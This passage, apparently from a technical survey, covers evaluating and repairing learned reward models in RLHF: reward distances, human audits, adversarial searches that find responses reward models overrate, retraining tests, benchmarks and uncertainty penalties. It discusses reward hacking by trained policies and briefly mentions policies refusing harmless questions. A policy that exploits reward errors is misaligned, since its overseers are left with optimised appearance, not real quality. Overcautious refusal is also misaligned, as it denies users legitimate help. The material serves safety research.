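Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate the same weakness. In a maze, it matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions, 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, and 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of random and expert actions, which sometimes got round the wall and then wandered. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. On the random transitions, a learned reward that produced a good policy had a larger distance from the true reward (0.036) than Mirage did.

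For the four ordinary learned rewards in that experiment, the distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three sets of transitions. So the choice of transitions matters most when a reward is right nearly everywhere and badly wrong in one place. Inducing points are prone to that kind of error.

The paper's guarantee has the same dependence. The regret from optimising one reward instead of the other is at most

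16K × (size of the reward) × distance / (1 − γ),

where K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy visits a transition more often than the comparison set includes it. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.001, the bound is 1.6 times the size of the reward if K is 1. If the policy spends all its time on a transition that makes up 0.1 per cent of the comparison set, K is at least 1,000 and the bound is 1,600 times the size of the reward, which is useless. Mixing transitions from the trained policy, the reference policy and the training data is a sensible way to keep K small.

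EPIC also draws S and S′ independently, so it compares rewards on transitions that could never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that such transitions lie outside the training distribution, so learned rewards are inaccurate on them. A compressed model could score badly because of errors on transitions that no policy can produce.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances between rewards that account for how the environment behaves. One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than a fixed policy's average choice from the same state. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the difference. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds worst-case regret above and below, so worst-case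 regret is low if and only if the distance is small.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. This is a useful improvement, but the proofs assume a finite number of states and an exact calculation. When Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from samples for a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of the correct 0, and the exact opposite of the true reward came out at 1.71. They attributed the inflation to sampling noise, which can only add to the estimate. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. An engineer can measure this noise by estimating the distance between the full model and a shaped copy of itself, and then worry only about distances well above that.

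For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, the advantage is the reward minus the average reward of reference responses to that prompt. Correlating these advantages is enough if people use the rewards only to rank responses to the same prompt. If they pool scores across prompts, the differences between prompt averages matter, and the engineer should not subtract the averages.

### Fresh human labels

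*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good behaviour on an optimised policy's responses. Old labels therefore can't replace new ones, and auditors should compare pairs of the trained policy's own responses without seeing the scores. A pair counts as an error if the reward model ranks it the opposite way from the auditors.

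A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 4.9 per cent, so 300 checks without an error show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Thirty checks without an error show only that it is below 9.5 per cent, and lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 error-free checks. A single error in 300 checks raises the bound to 1.6 per cent.

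The checks have to be independent. Three hundred pairs drawn from ten prompts provide much less evidence than one pair from each of 300 prompts. The bound applies only to the policy that produced the sample, so after further training it has to be recalculated from a new sample. Even a 1 per cent rate of bad answers may be far too high, because a system that answers a million questions a day could give 10,000 bad answers daily.

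People should also label a second sample from the highest-scored outputs, where overestimates tend to collect. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, cite a study by Bai and others in which a reward model was worse at predicting human preferences on responses it scored more highly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, including 80 of the 500 with the highest scores. A random sample of 300 contains 3 wrong outputs on average, while a random 300 from the top 500 contains 48. The second sample is a better guide to what best-of-n sampling or more training would select. But its 16 per cent error rate doesn't measure the error rate among the policy's usual outputs, so a team should report the two rates separately.

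Human labels contain mistakes as well. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined a reward model trained on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After training, it still contradicted the human choice on 26 per cent of those pairs. GPT-4, used as a separate labeller, agreed with the humans on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model matched their choice both before and after this training, but on only 34 per cent of those where it contradicted their choice both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that noisy labels are partly responsible. That is plausible, though the two models could also share a bias.

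If raters mislabel 5 per cent of pairs, even a perfect reward model will appear to make about 15 errors in 300 checks. Several people should therefore recheck every disagreement. They should also recheck some of the agreements, because a wrong label can hide a real error by the model.

### The base-rate problem

An alarm, such as a threshold on ensemble disagreement, can help decide which outputs to label. But when errors are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of the wrong outputs but also goes off for 5 per cent of the good ones. It will then flag 90 wrong outputs and 495 good ones.

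| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 15 per cent of the flagged outputs are wrong, but the alarm still saves a lot of labelling. People find 90 errors by labelling the 585 flagged outputs, and would need to label about 9,000 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

The ten errors the alarm missed are the silent failures. If a team labels 300 of the unflagged outputs at random, it has a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A team that labels no unflagged outputs cannot estimate how many errors its alarm misses. The 90 per cent figure would normally come from failures the team already knew about, so the alarm may do much worse on a new kind of failure.

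### Searching for failures

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. An adversarial search instead tries to produce outputs that the reward model gets wrong. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They tried this on three leading reward models. Four people then judged 50 samples per method, without knowing which method had produced each response. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, where success means that people preferred the response with the lower reward.

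| Target reward model | Synonym swaps | Ordinary over-training | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13 | 24 | 83 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18 | 18 | 79 |

The paper claims success rates of over 80 per cent, which is slightly too high for the last model. The failures were crude, but few people would have thought to test for them. One model rewarded responses that only repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation.

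Using a language model instead of human judges would have hidden much of this. Llama 405B counted 24 per cent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target as successful, while people counted 83 per cent. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule that required the language model to give the same verdict with the responses in either order. But Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too.

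The attacks hardly carried over from one reward model to another. Failures found in a full model may be a poor guide to those of its compressed copy, so an engineer should repeat the search on the copy. If the full model is the second scorer, the engineer can search for outputs that only the compressed model overrates, without human labels. In the cup example, searching all tilts for the largest gap between the two models' scores would quickly find the empty cup. To find generalisation error, the engineer should use a reward model trained on separate data as the second scorer. Even then, the search can miss an error that both models make.

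Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, present REFORM, a method for finding mis-scored responses without a second reward model. It uses the reward model's scores to steer a language model that reliably writes good responses towards responses that score badly. It also steers a language model that writes bad responses towards responses that score well. REFORM found more mis-scored good responses than random changes or prompts about specific attributes did, and did about as well as those methods on bad responses. Gemini, rather than people, judged whether the responses were still good or bad.

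Both papers added the failures to the training data. Bukharin and colleagues found that after two rounds, with about 1,000 examples added in each, their search no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell, but the method took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Pathmanathan and Huang added variants of only 5 per cent of the training pairs. Their reward models became more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, though not to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one data set and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on another. With 512 test pairs in each set, these drops could be due to chance.

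A 100 per cent success rate means that the search could always find a bad response with a high reward. A normal policy might not produce such a response, so the success rate of a search is not an error rate. A failed search doesn't prove that a reward model is sound, because a different search might succeed.

### Training a new policy from scratch

Reward models are often trained alongside a policy. Such a model may be accurate only in the states that the policy visited during training, so the policy's good behaviour doesn't show that the model is accurate elsewhere. The retraining test involves freezing the reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch and evaluating the result.

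Gleave and colleagues had already seen this problem in their maze. They used an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a policy alongside each reward. Two of these policies earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same two learned rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

McKinney and colleagues studied the effect in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with rewards learned from comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed, varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, and did 50 retraining runs per setting. More training improved the original policy but made the retrained ones worse. Their explanation is that a better policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons provide little information about bad or middling behaviour, and a new policy that starts out behaving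 badly gets poor guidance. They found no significant effect of this kind in small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task.

In one of those grid worlds, where the agent should stay in an inner room, some policies retrained on a single reward network earned almost no reward. The network had mistakenly given high rewards to parts of the outer room that the original policy rarely visited. Averaging the outputs of five networks lowered these rewards, and every retrained policy then did at least as well as the original.

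A compressed model is especially likely to fail this test if its inducing points or distillation inputs come from the original policy's states. Training one set of new policies on the compressed model and another on the full model can help locate the fault. If only the policies trained on the compressed model behave badly, compression is the likely cause. If both sets do, the problem is generalisation error or the training algorithm. Real tasks have no true reward to check against, so people have to judge the behaviour. For language models, a fresh start means training again from the reference policy rather than from random weights.

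More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human preferences to correct hand-written rewards, then retrained policies with new random seeds. The retrained policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. However, performance in glucose monitoring deteriorated when training ran substantially longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends keeping to the original number of steps. That is sensible for deployment, but a test should run longer to find out how far training can continue before performance deteriorates.

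Good behaviour after retraining can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The policy still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Repeating the test with the best option removed would expose the mistake.

### How well benchmarks predict the result

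RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, can't replace these checks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. In another case, adversarial training let policies train two to three times as long before they deteriorated, but raised the reward model's RewardBench score only from 83.3 to 84.0.

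*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original RewardBench test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and in most categories the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The Ties category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. This is a good addition because training pushes a policy towards answers with higher reward, even when the difference in reward is meaningless.

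Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, but Malik and colleagues claim only that the scores are a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. Policies could turn out much worse if the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, so choosing the highest-scoring reward model doesn't ensure a good result. This could affect anyone who distils a reward model into a small network from another family.

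Other benchmarks vary widely in how well they predict policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on the multilingual benchmark M-RewardBench explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained over 60 per cent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its own benchmark predicts policy quality significantly better than others do. Such claims need independent confirmation, because a benchmark tends to do well on the outcomes its designers had in mind.

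Part of the difficulty is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that some mistakes do no harm during training and may even help. Its measures weight mistakes by the harm they do. They usually predicted policy quality better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A fixed benchmark also can't contain the responses that a future policy will learn to write. Shewale and colleagues' tests of quantised models showed that compression can reverse over a hundred decisions while barely changing accuracy. A low benchmark score is therefore a good reason to reject a compressed reward model, but a model that scores well still needs testing on the policy's own outputs.

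## Acting on a warning

A team that gets a warning about a state can subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the state's reward, drop the sample, pass it to the full model or a stronger judge, collect human labels and refit the reward model, or stop optimising. Subtracting and dropping require almost no computation once the uncertainty is available, but neither adds information about the state. A judge or human labels add information but cost more. Stopping is easy but gives up any further improvement.

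### Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty

A lower confidence bound is the predicted reward minus k standard deviations, where the designer chooses k. The policy trains on the bound instead of the prediction. The table applies this bound with k = 2 to the two-point cup example, in which nobody has judged the empty cup.

| State | Predicted reward | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Lower bound with the variance set to zero |
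|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cup | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Slight spill | −2.00 | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Empty cup | −0.02 | 1 | −2.02 | −0.02 |

With the exact variance, the upright cup wins. If the implementation sets the variance to zero, as GPIRL does, the empty cup wins however large k is.

The ranking also depends on the multiplier k. The empty cup ranks below the upright cup once k exceeds 0.98, but below the slight spill only once k exceeds 1.98. With k = 1.5, a robot that had to choose between a slight spill and an empty cup would still empty the cup.

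A lower bound doesn't remove the problem of the arbitrary zero. If the stored rewards were −10 and −11 and the kernel stayed the same, the empty cup would have a lower bound of about −2.09, far above the rewards of both known states, unless the engineer subtracted the average stored reward before fitting.

A lower bound can also help without policy training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses one to choose among N answers from a language model.

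### Ensembles and PURM

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested penalties in the setup that Gao and colleagues introduced. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

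With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, using the lowest score or the variance penalty never led to overoptimisation, but using the mean did when labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 per cent higher when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final score.

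With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20 per cent when it trained with the variance penalty. So the penalty kept the policy where the models agreed. It can't correct errors that all five share. Also, because another reward model evaluated the policy, the results don't show what people would have preferred.

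Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, replaced the ensemble with a single network, PURM, that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. They measure uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses. For two responses A and B, the overlap is

√(2σ_A σ_B / (σ_A² + σ_B²)) × exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (4(σ_A² + σ_B²))),

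which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distant ones. The policy's reward is μ minus 10 times the average overlap.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter policy was trained on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's responses against GPT-4o's. Before this training, the policy won 14.6 per cent of the time.

| Reward used in training | Step at which the win rate peaked | Peak win rate, % |
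|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Mean of five models | 896 | 47.0 |
| Lowest of five models | 896 | 50.3 |
| Five models with variance penalty | 896 | 47.8 |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7 |

PURM's lead is large enough to be encouraging, although the table has no error bars and no humans judged the responses. The ensembles did worse than in the earlier study. They delayed the peak, but only the lowest-score rule raised it, and only by 1.2 points.

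PURM's uncertainty measure can miss silent failures. If every response has σ = 1, a response whose mean matches the others has an overlap of 1 and a penalty of 10. A response that the model wrongly rates 4 points above all the others has an overlap of only 0.14 and a penalty of 1.4. The formula therefore gives its smallest penalties to confident overestimates. Sun and colleagues found that PURM's uncertainty rose on legal, mathematical, Chinese and Japanese text, while an ensemble's hardly changed. But those tests changed only the subject or language, and did not use responses that a policy had learned to write for a high score.

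### How large the penalty should be

The three ensemble rules look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. An imagined adversary replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays a price of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

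−β log(average of exp(−r/β) over p).

The result is the mean when β is very large, because the adversary can barely change p, and the lowest possible reward when β is close to zero. If p is Gaussian with variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with a multiplier of 1/(2β). The paper sets β equal to the KL penalty weight in policy training, so there is no separate multiplier to tune, but notes that the two numbers have different roles and could differ.

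For the empty cup, β = 0.25 gives a score of −2.02, the same as the lower bound above. With β = 1, the empty cup scores −0.52, which is higher than the upright cup's score.

The Gaussian version can also be too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −1.60, but the Gaussian version gives −3.92, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

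Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at about 71 per cent for five models. If the five scores are independent and normally distributed, about 1.8 per cent of responses will have an estimated variance below a tenth of the true variance. A search through a hundred unfamiliar responses will therefore usually find one or two that receive almost no penalty, and optimisation favours those. The paper reports no experiments, so its recommended multiplier is untested.

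### Dropping or down-weighting the sample

A team can reduce an uncertain reward's influence on training instead of lowering the reward itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for GRPO, which standardises rewards within a group of responses to one prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good response gets a reward of 8 and a padded, repetitive one gets 20, which raises the mean reward of the four responses to 9. The good response's standardised score is then −0.15 and the padded one's is +1.66, so training discourages the good response.

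Their method, UARM, trains the reward model on numerical ratings to predict a range for each response, and treats a wide range as noise. It then multiplies each standardised score by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise. If a response's noise variance is nine times the signal variance, its weight is 0.1.

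This nearly removes the padded response's own influence, but the formula still uses the unweighted group mean, so the good response remains below average. Removing the padded response before calculating the mean would lower the mean to 5.3, below the good response's score.

Dropping a sample also has a different effect from penalising it. If training ignores every empty cup, a policy that already empties cups gets no signal to stop, whereas penalising empty cups with a lower confidence bound discourages the policy from emptying them.

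*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward's contribution where an ensemble's predictions differ or human ratings vary. Anyone doing this by multiplication should scale the standardised scores rather than the raw rewards, because halving a raw reward of −2 raises it to −1 and makes the uncertain state look better.

The reported experiments on UARM test only how well the reward model predicts existing ratings, although Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment. On the half of each test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty, UARM explained 54.3, 79.4 and 98.5 per cent of the variation in ratings on three data sets, compared with 52.7, 77.0 and 95.5 per cent for the best of the other methods. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work. They also warn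 that the calibration, which uses held-out data from the training distribution, may fail when the policy moves far from that data.

### Whether penalties make policies timid

A penalty, like a pessimistic prior mean, can keep a policy away from unfamiliar states that are good. Penalties can also be too strong. When Sun and colleagues raised their penalty multiplier from 10 to 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the lowest score can sometimes reduce performance.

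The objection also has a theoretical version. Hahami and colleagues show that Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty, with no adversary, changes the Gaussian formula to μ + σ²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Pessimism is therefore a choice to guard against bad cases, and uncertainty alone doesn't require it. The choice still seems right for a policy trained hard against a fixed reward model, because optimisation pushes the policy towards overestimated rewards and a bonus would strengthen that push.

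The experiments offer some reassurance. Coste and colleagues found that both conservative rules matched or beat the average single reward model at every KL weight tested. A KL penalty restrains the policy everywhere, even where the reward model is reliable, while an uncertainty penalty acts mainly where the reward models disagree, so it can restrain the policy less overall. In two examples from Sun and colleagues, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model was more cautious, refusing harmless questions that the PURM-trained policy answered. But neither study measured whether the policy missed rare, unusually good responses, which is the main worry.

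Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a different kind of caution may even backfire. They first trained a language model on recorded preferences, with three strengths of penalty for leaving its reference policy, and then trained it further against three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the strength of the first penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. This is weak evidence, because three settings would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The strength of the first penalty also set that of the second-stage penalty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. It also didn't test a penalty on uncertain rewards.

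### Passing the case to the full model or a judge

If the scores for all answers to a new kind of question are equally uncertain, a penalty for uncertainty lowers them all by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the team needs a second opinion on the answers.

The easiest way to check a compressed model's score is to run the full model. If the training data include an empty cup, the full Gaussian process scores it almost correctly, and no further check is needed. If the full model is also uncertain, a stronger judge or a person should review the case.

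Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Their reward model compares two responses directly, which avoids the problem that rewards have no common zero, and estimates how uncertain the comparison is. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, whose verdict replaces the reward model's prediction.

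On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right on 87.3 per cent of pairs and the judge alone on 92.3 per cent. Sending the most uncertain 9.2 per cent of pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 89.2 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. The uncertainty-based run took 245 seconds, against 107 with no judge and 1,113 when the judge handled every pair.

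They then trained policies with the combined system on about 20,000 prompts. The table shows the policies' win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model grades responses to open-ended requests. A policy trained without the judge scored 28.1 per cent.

| Share of pairs passed on as uncertain | Win rate, uncertain pairs passed on | Win rate, similar number of random pairs passed on |
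|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.5 |
| 9.0% | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| 18.3% | 29.8 | 28.5 |

Choosing uncertain pairs beat choosing random ones each time, but the gain over using no judge was at most 1.7 points. Two of the three versions that chose pairs at random scored below the policy trained without a judge, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise.

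The approach only works if the uncertainty estimate picks out the right cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about any judge that uses little compute and should request further guidance when it needs it. The paper also warns that judges built from general-purpose language models don't automatically have calibrated uncertainty. The scalding drink, for example, would never reach the judge, because its variance is zero. If a small random share of confident cases is also passed on, such a failure has at least some chance of reaching the judge.

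### Collecting labels and refitting

A judge's verdict corrects one decision, but the reward model will make the same mistake again unless someone refits it. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding the answers to the training data, but did not test this. Published tests of refitting a reward stored at inducing points are hard to find, but the cup example shows what to expect.

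Suppose people judge the empty cup, and the team adds an inducing point at x = 4 with a reward of −5.

| Tilt x | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (emptied the other way) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −1.29 | −1.92 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −3.30 |
| 4 | −0.02 | −5.00 |
| 6 (upside down) | 0.00 | −0.67 |

The new point corrects the prediction for the empty cup and improves the predictions near it. But an upside-down cup still ranks above an upright one, as does a cup emptied the other way, so the policy may move to one of those states. The team should keep using the lower confidence bound after refitting. The upside-down cup has a standard deviation of 0.99, so its lower bound with k = 2 is −2.65.

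Comparisons make it harder to set the stored value. If the empty cup's true reward is 3 below that of a slight spill, people will prefer the spill 95 per cent of the time. If it is 8 below, they will almost always prefer the spill. A handful of answers isn't enough to distinguish these two cases, although either value would be low enough to stop the robot from emptying the cup.

Adding a new point is enough when the kernel already distinguishes the failed state from the known ones. It isn't enough for the scalding drink, because the kernel gives temperature zero weight. Suppose people give a hot spill (x = 1, 70 °C) a reward of −10. The kernel treats it as the same state as the cold spill, which has a reward of −2. The model can't fit both values exactly, and if it allows for noise, it will average them. With one label of each kind, it predicts about −6 for both spills. With nine cold labels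 and one hot one, it predicts −2.8 for both, which is still far too high for the hot spill and now too low for the cold one.

The team therefore has to relearn the kernel weights. One label from a hot state can be enough to raise the weight on temperature. With one label of each kind and a noise variance of 0.01, averaging the two lowers the log-likelihood by 1,600, while GPIRL's prior subtracts less than 0.1 for a temperature weight of 0.1. But if the optimiser can also raise the noise variance, it may treat the conflict between labels as human inconsistency and leave the weight at zero. If temperature isn't on the feature list, someone has to add it first.

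With the weight at 0.1 and a new point for the hot spill, the model stores −2 and −10 correctly. It also predicts −6.0 for a hot drink in an upright cup, although carrying one may be harmless. People should therefore also label some safe hot drinks. Changing a weight changes predictions everywhere, so the team has to repeat its earlier checks.

The variance before refitting helps the engineer choose a repair. If it was high, adding a new point may be enough. If it was close to zero and several people confirm that the reward was wrong, the fault probably lies in the kernel or the features. Similarly, new labels can't help a linear layer on a frozen embedding separate two responses with the same embedding, so the engineer has to retrain the network underneath.

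### Stopping

Stopping early can preserve most of the benefit of training. In the PURM experiment, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model improved from a win rate of 14.6 per cent to 49.1 per cent by step 640, then got worse. Stopping at the peak would have captured 86 per cent of the improvement that PURM achieved, without an uncertainty estimate.

The reward model's score keeps rising after the policy's actual quality peaks, so finding the peak requires outside judgements. A team can save copies of the policy during training, have people compare their outputs, and go back to the best copy. Rising disagreement in an ensemble of reward models is also a sign that it is time to check, and it takes less work to measure, although nobody has established how much of a rise is too much.

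Stopping is also the right response when each refit only moves the policy to a new failure, or when one bad action could do serious harm. Stopping does not undo what the policy has already learned, so if the policy already empties cups, the team has to return to a copy from before it started doing so.
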